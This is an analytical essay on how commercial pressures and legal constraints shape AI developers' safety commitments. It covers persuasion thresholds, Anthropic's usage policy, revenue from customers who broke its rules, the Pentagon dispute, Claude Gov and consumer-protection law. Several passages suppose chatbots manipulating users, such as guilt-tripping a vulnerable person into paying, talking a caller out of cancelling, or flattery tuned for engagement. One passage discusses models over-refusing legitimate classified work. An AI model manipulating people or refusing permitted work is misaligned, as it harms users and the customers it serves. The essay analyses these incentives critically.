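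The disagreement matters less for commercial persuasion than it appears to. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a pushy shopping assistant led 100 million people to waste $20 a year each, the loss would be $2 billion a year, or 1% of a $200 billion threshold. Google's threshold also requires severe harm. A model trained to sell water bottles would therefore probably have passed under any of the three frameworks, including OpenAI's old one.

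When OpenAI removed its requirement to rate every model for persuasion, it was no longer obliged to run the tests that such ratings need. With those ratings, readers could have compared one release with the next. They would have shown changes like the large rise in persuasiveness that Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o.

### Rules about what customers may do

Since its decision, OpenAI has handled persuasion through rules about how people use a model instead of a rule about what the model can do. Anthropic recently rewrote its own usage rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 with the September 2025 version.

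Some changes restrict marketers. Anthropic now bans fake reviews, fake accounts and networks of websites built to influence search results and AI answers. Other changes give customers more freedom. Anthropic removed a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". It also took automatically generated news and media content off its list of high-risk uses, which had required human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. Rijo writes that the policy "says more about deception and less about specific business models".

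The marketer with the water bottle can therefore ask Claude for a hundred honest descriptions, but not for praise from invented customers. The restriction protects shoppers, who pay Anthropic nothing. There is little reason to think the looser rules are a concession to revenue, because nothing suggests that political campaigns or publishers make up much of Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic can also now restrict customers if it suspects a violation, whereas under the old policy it had to learn of one first. It has added a warning as a milder response. Customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards if they pass a verification programme. Claude's behaviour therefore depends partly on who is using it, and Anthropic can make that adjustment in the filters around a model without retraining it.

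### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Enforcing usage rules can cost a developer money. Anthropic told investors that, by its estimate, 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers who had broken its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the figure covers revenue that Anthropic recorded from these customers before it limited or ended their access, and isn't a forecast that Anthropic will lose all of this business. Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so it may earn the money weeks before it detects a problem. It expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink, but warned that some users would return through new accounts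 and that better monitoring could raise the estimate by uncovering violations it had missed. The amended filing of 2 November repeats the estimate.

Anthropic did not identify the customers. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts think much of the money came from distillation, in which one company trains its model on another model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic had already accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

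Those campaigns alone could not have produced anywhere near $1.7 billion. If each exchange used 10,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, it would cost 14 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's price, and 16 million exchanges would cost $2.2 million. Even at $9 each, the cost of a long coding task, the total would be $144 million. Either distillation grew enormously after February or most of the money came from other breaches. The accused developers were also evading Anthropic's country restrictions, and ordinary businesses in those countries may have done the same to write code.

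Anthropic's other disclosures don't settle this. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons and distillation, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical. Anthropic (2026) also reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Many of these may have been free accounts, and a count of bans doesn't measure the money involved.

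The sum makes this case look like a stronger test of principle against revenue than it is. A rival that copies Claude pays Anthropic today and takes its customers later, so Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to ban it. A better test would be whether Anthropic bans a large customer that poses no competitive threat but breaks a rule protecting third parties. Anthropic has not published figures that would separate the two motives.

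This case is also about sales and provides little evidence about training. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained Claude to please the violators. They might have had a small, accidental effect on its training if Anthropic used traffic statistics to choose Claude's training tasks and a few per cent of the traffic came from distillers asking exam-like questions.

### The Pentagon dispute and the government models

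Anthropic's dispute with the American military is a clearer case of refusing a customer. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In February 2026 President Trump announced that the whole federal government had been told to stop using Claude, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

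Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with it, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case.

The direct sales at stake were small. The department's July 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year, which is about 0.7% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate in February 2026. The indirect cost could be far larger. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or drop purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic could not have known in February how much this would cost, and it has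 kept to its position since, so the dispute is good evidence that it will sometimes give up revenue to keep a stated limit.

The dispute, though, was over what the contract would let the government do with Claude. Anthropic could have given way without changing any reward signals, so we can't infer from its refusal whether it resists customers' influence on training.

The government models are more direct evidence about training, because a group of customers asked for different behaviour and got it. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for American national security agencies in response to their feedback. The models were better at handling intelligence documents and languages important to national security, and they refused less often when working with classified material. Anthropic said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

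Whether this weakened a safety commitment depends on what the ordinary models had been refusing. A model that refuses to summarize a secret report for an analyst with the proper clearance, because of the word "classified", is making a mistake, and correcting it doesn't weaken a commitment. Helping the same analyst with something the model ought to decline would. Outsiders can't inspect the refusals to see which kind disappeared.

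Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access Claude models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. This exemption matters because a customer with enough money or influence could, in principle, get a model trained to somewhat different standards while everyone else's model stays the same. That would affect ordinary users less than relaxing Claude's standards for everybody, but the public would also see less of it.

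### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic has long argued that safety helps it sell its models. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said that customers want models that are powerful and dependable, and that nobody asks for a less safe product. If that is right, commercial pressure would strengthen safety commitments, and developers that rely on businesses would gain the most from keeping them.

The evidence partly supports the argument. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but these companies might have bought Claude only because it is very good at coding. McKinsey's 2025 survey, *The State of AI*, found that about half of the respondents whose organisations used AI had seen at least one bad consequence. Nearly a third reported consequences of inaccurate output, the most common problem.

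Inaccuracy hurts the buyer. So do leaked data, downtime and an agent that deletes the wrong files, and a company will pay to avoid all of them. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers. A developer will add a safeguard that costs *c* on commercial grounds if

$$h_{\text{buyer}} + \lambda h_{\text{others}} > c$$

Here *h* is the harm the safeguard prevents, either to buyers or to other people, and λ is the share of other people's harm that the developer would pay for through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. The formula assumes that buyers pay the full value of any harm they avoid. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and saves buyers $12 million, the developer adds it regardless of how it affects other people. If another safeguard costs the same but saves buyers only $2 million and other people $50 million, the developer adds it only if λ is above 16%.

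For catastrophes, λ could be very low, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. The market therefore provides the least incentive to prevent the harms that safety researchers fear most.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a related complaint about disclosure. Securities law requires companies to describe the risks to people who buy their shares. Anthropic did so at great length but wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and Chakravorti calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The gap exists partly because a prospectus is written for investors, but no other document gives the public comparable detail under threat of legal liability.

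Safeguards can also reduce sales. Sacra, citing the prospectus, notes that stronger safeguards can limit where Anthropic deploys a model or delay its release. Competition could increase those losses. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic had become much more careful about dangerous questions. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), she wonders whether they will "rethink some of those guardrails" as they compete with open Chinese models that answer more freely.

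So business customers probably push developers towards accuracy, security and predictable behaviour, but much less towards protecting people outside their contract with the developer, such as a caller who wants to cancel a phone plan and is being talked out of it by the phone company's chatbot.

### What boards, courts and regulators can enforce

If customers won't pay to protect other people, someone else has to require developers to protect them. The table lists who could act against a developer and how.

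| Constraint | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware public benefit law | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Sue directors who fail to balance profit with the public benefit |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Elect and remove a majority of the board |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | National authorities | Fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
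| California's companion chatbot law | People whom a violation has injured | Win a court order and at least $1,000 per violation |
| US consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and obtain orders against unfair or deceptive practices |

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets a board turn down profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have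 considered other interests besides the price.

Allowing directors to refuse profit is much weaker than requiring them to. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve, and it gives no right to sue to people who merely benefit from the company's purpose. A subscriber harmed by a model's flattery therefore could not sue under it. OpenAI accepted a stricter duty in October 2025, when it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. Flattery and overlong answers might not count as safety or security questions.

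Anthropic's trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of the directors. In other shareholder votes, the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. A board elected by the trust could order an audit of reward signals, but the structure doesn't require one.

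The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law against harmful persuasion. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that nudged readers towards a sponsored e-book would almost certainly not meet the last condition. A companion app that used guilt to keep a vulnerable person paying might meet all of them. The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so Anthropic, with revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, could be fined at most about $320 million in 2026.

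California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if users might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Legislators dropped the provision most relevant to how developers train such chatbots, which appeared in an early draft and would have restricted rewards designed to encourage excessive engagement. A company can therefore comply with the law and still train a companion chatbot to keep adults talking for as long as possible.

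American consumer protection law covers AI companies through its general ban on deceiving customers, and a published promise can become the basis of a case. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible violations. If OpenAI had told users that it did not optimise answers for revenue while its staff were doing so, that could be deception even if no single answer was false. The FTC has made companies delete models before, including in a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition on users' photos after misleading them. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so the order would be the main penalty.

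The FTC could also use a subpoena to investigate intent, which outsiders can only guess at. It can demand reward specifications, the results of rejected A/B tests and the messages in which managers chose between models. It would still have to ask for the right records, and the public might see them only if the case reached court.
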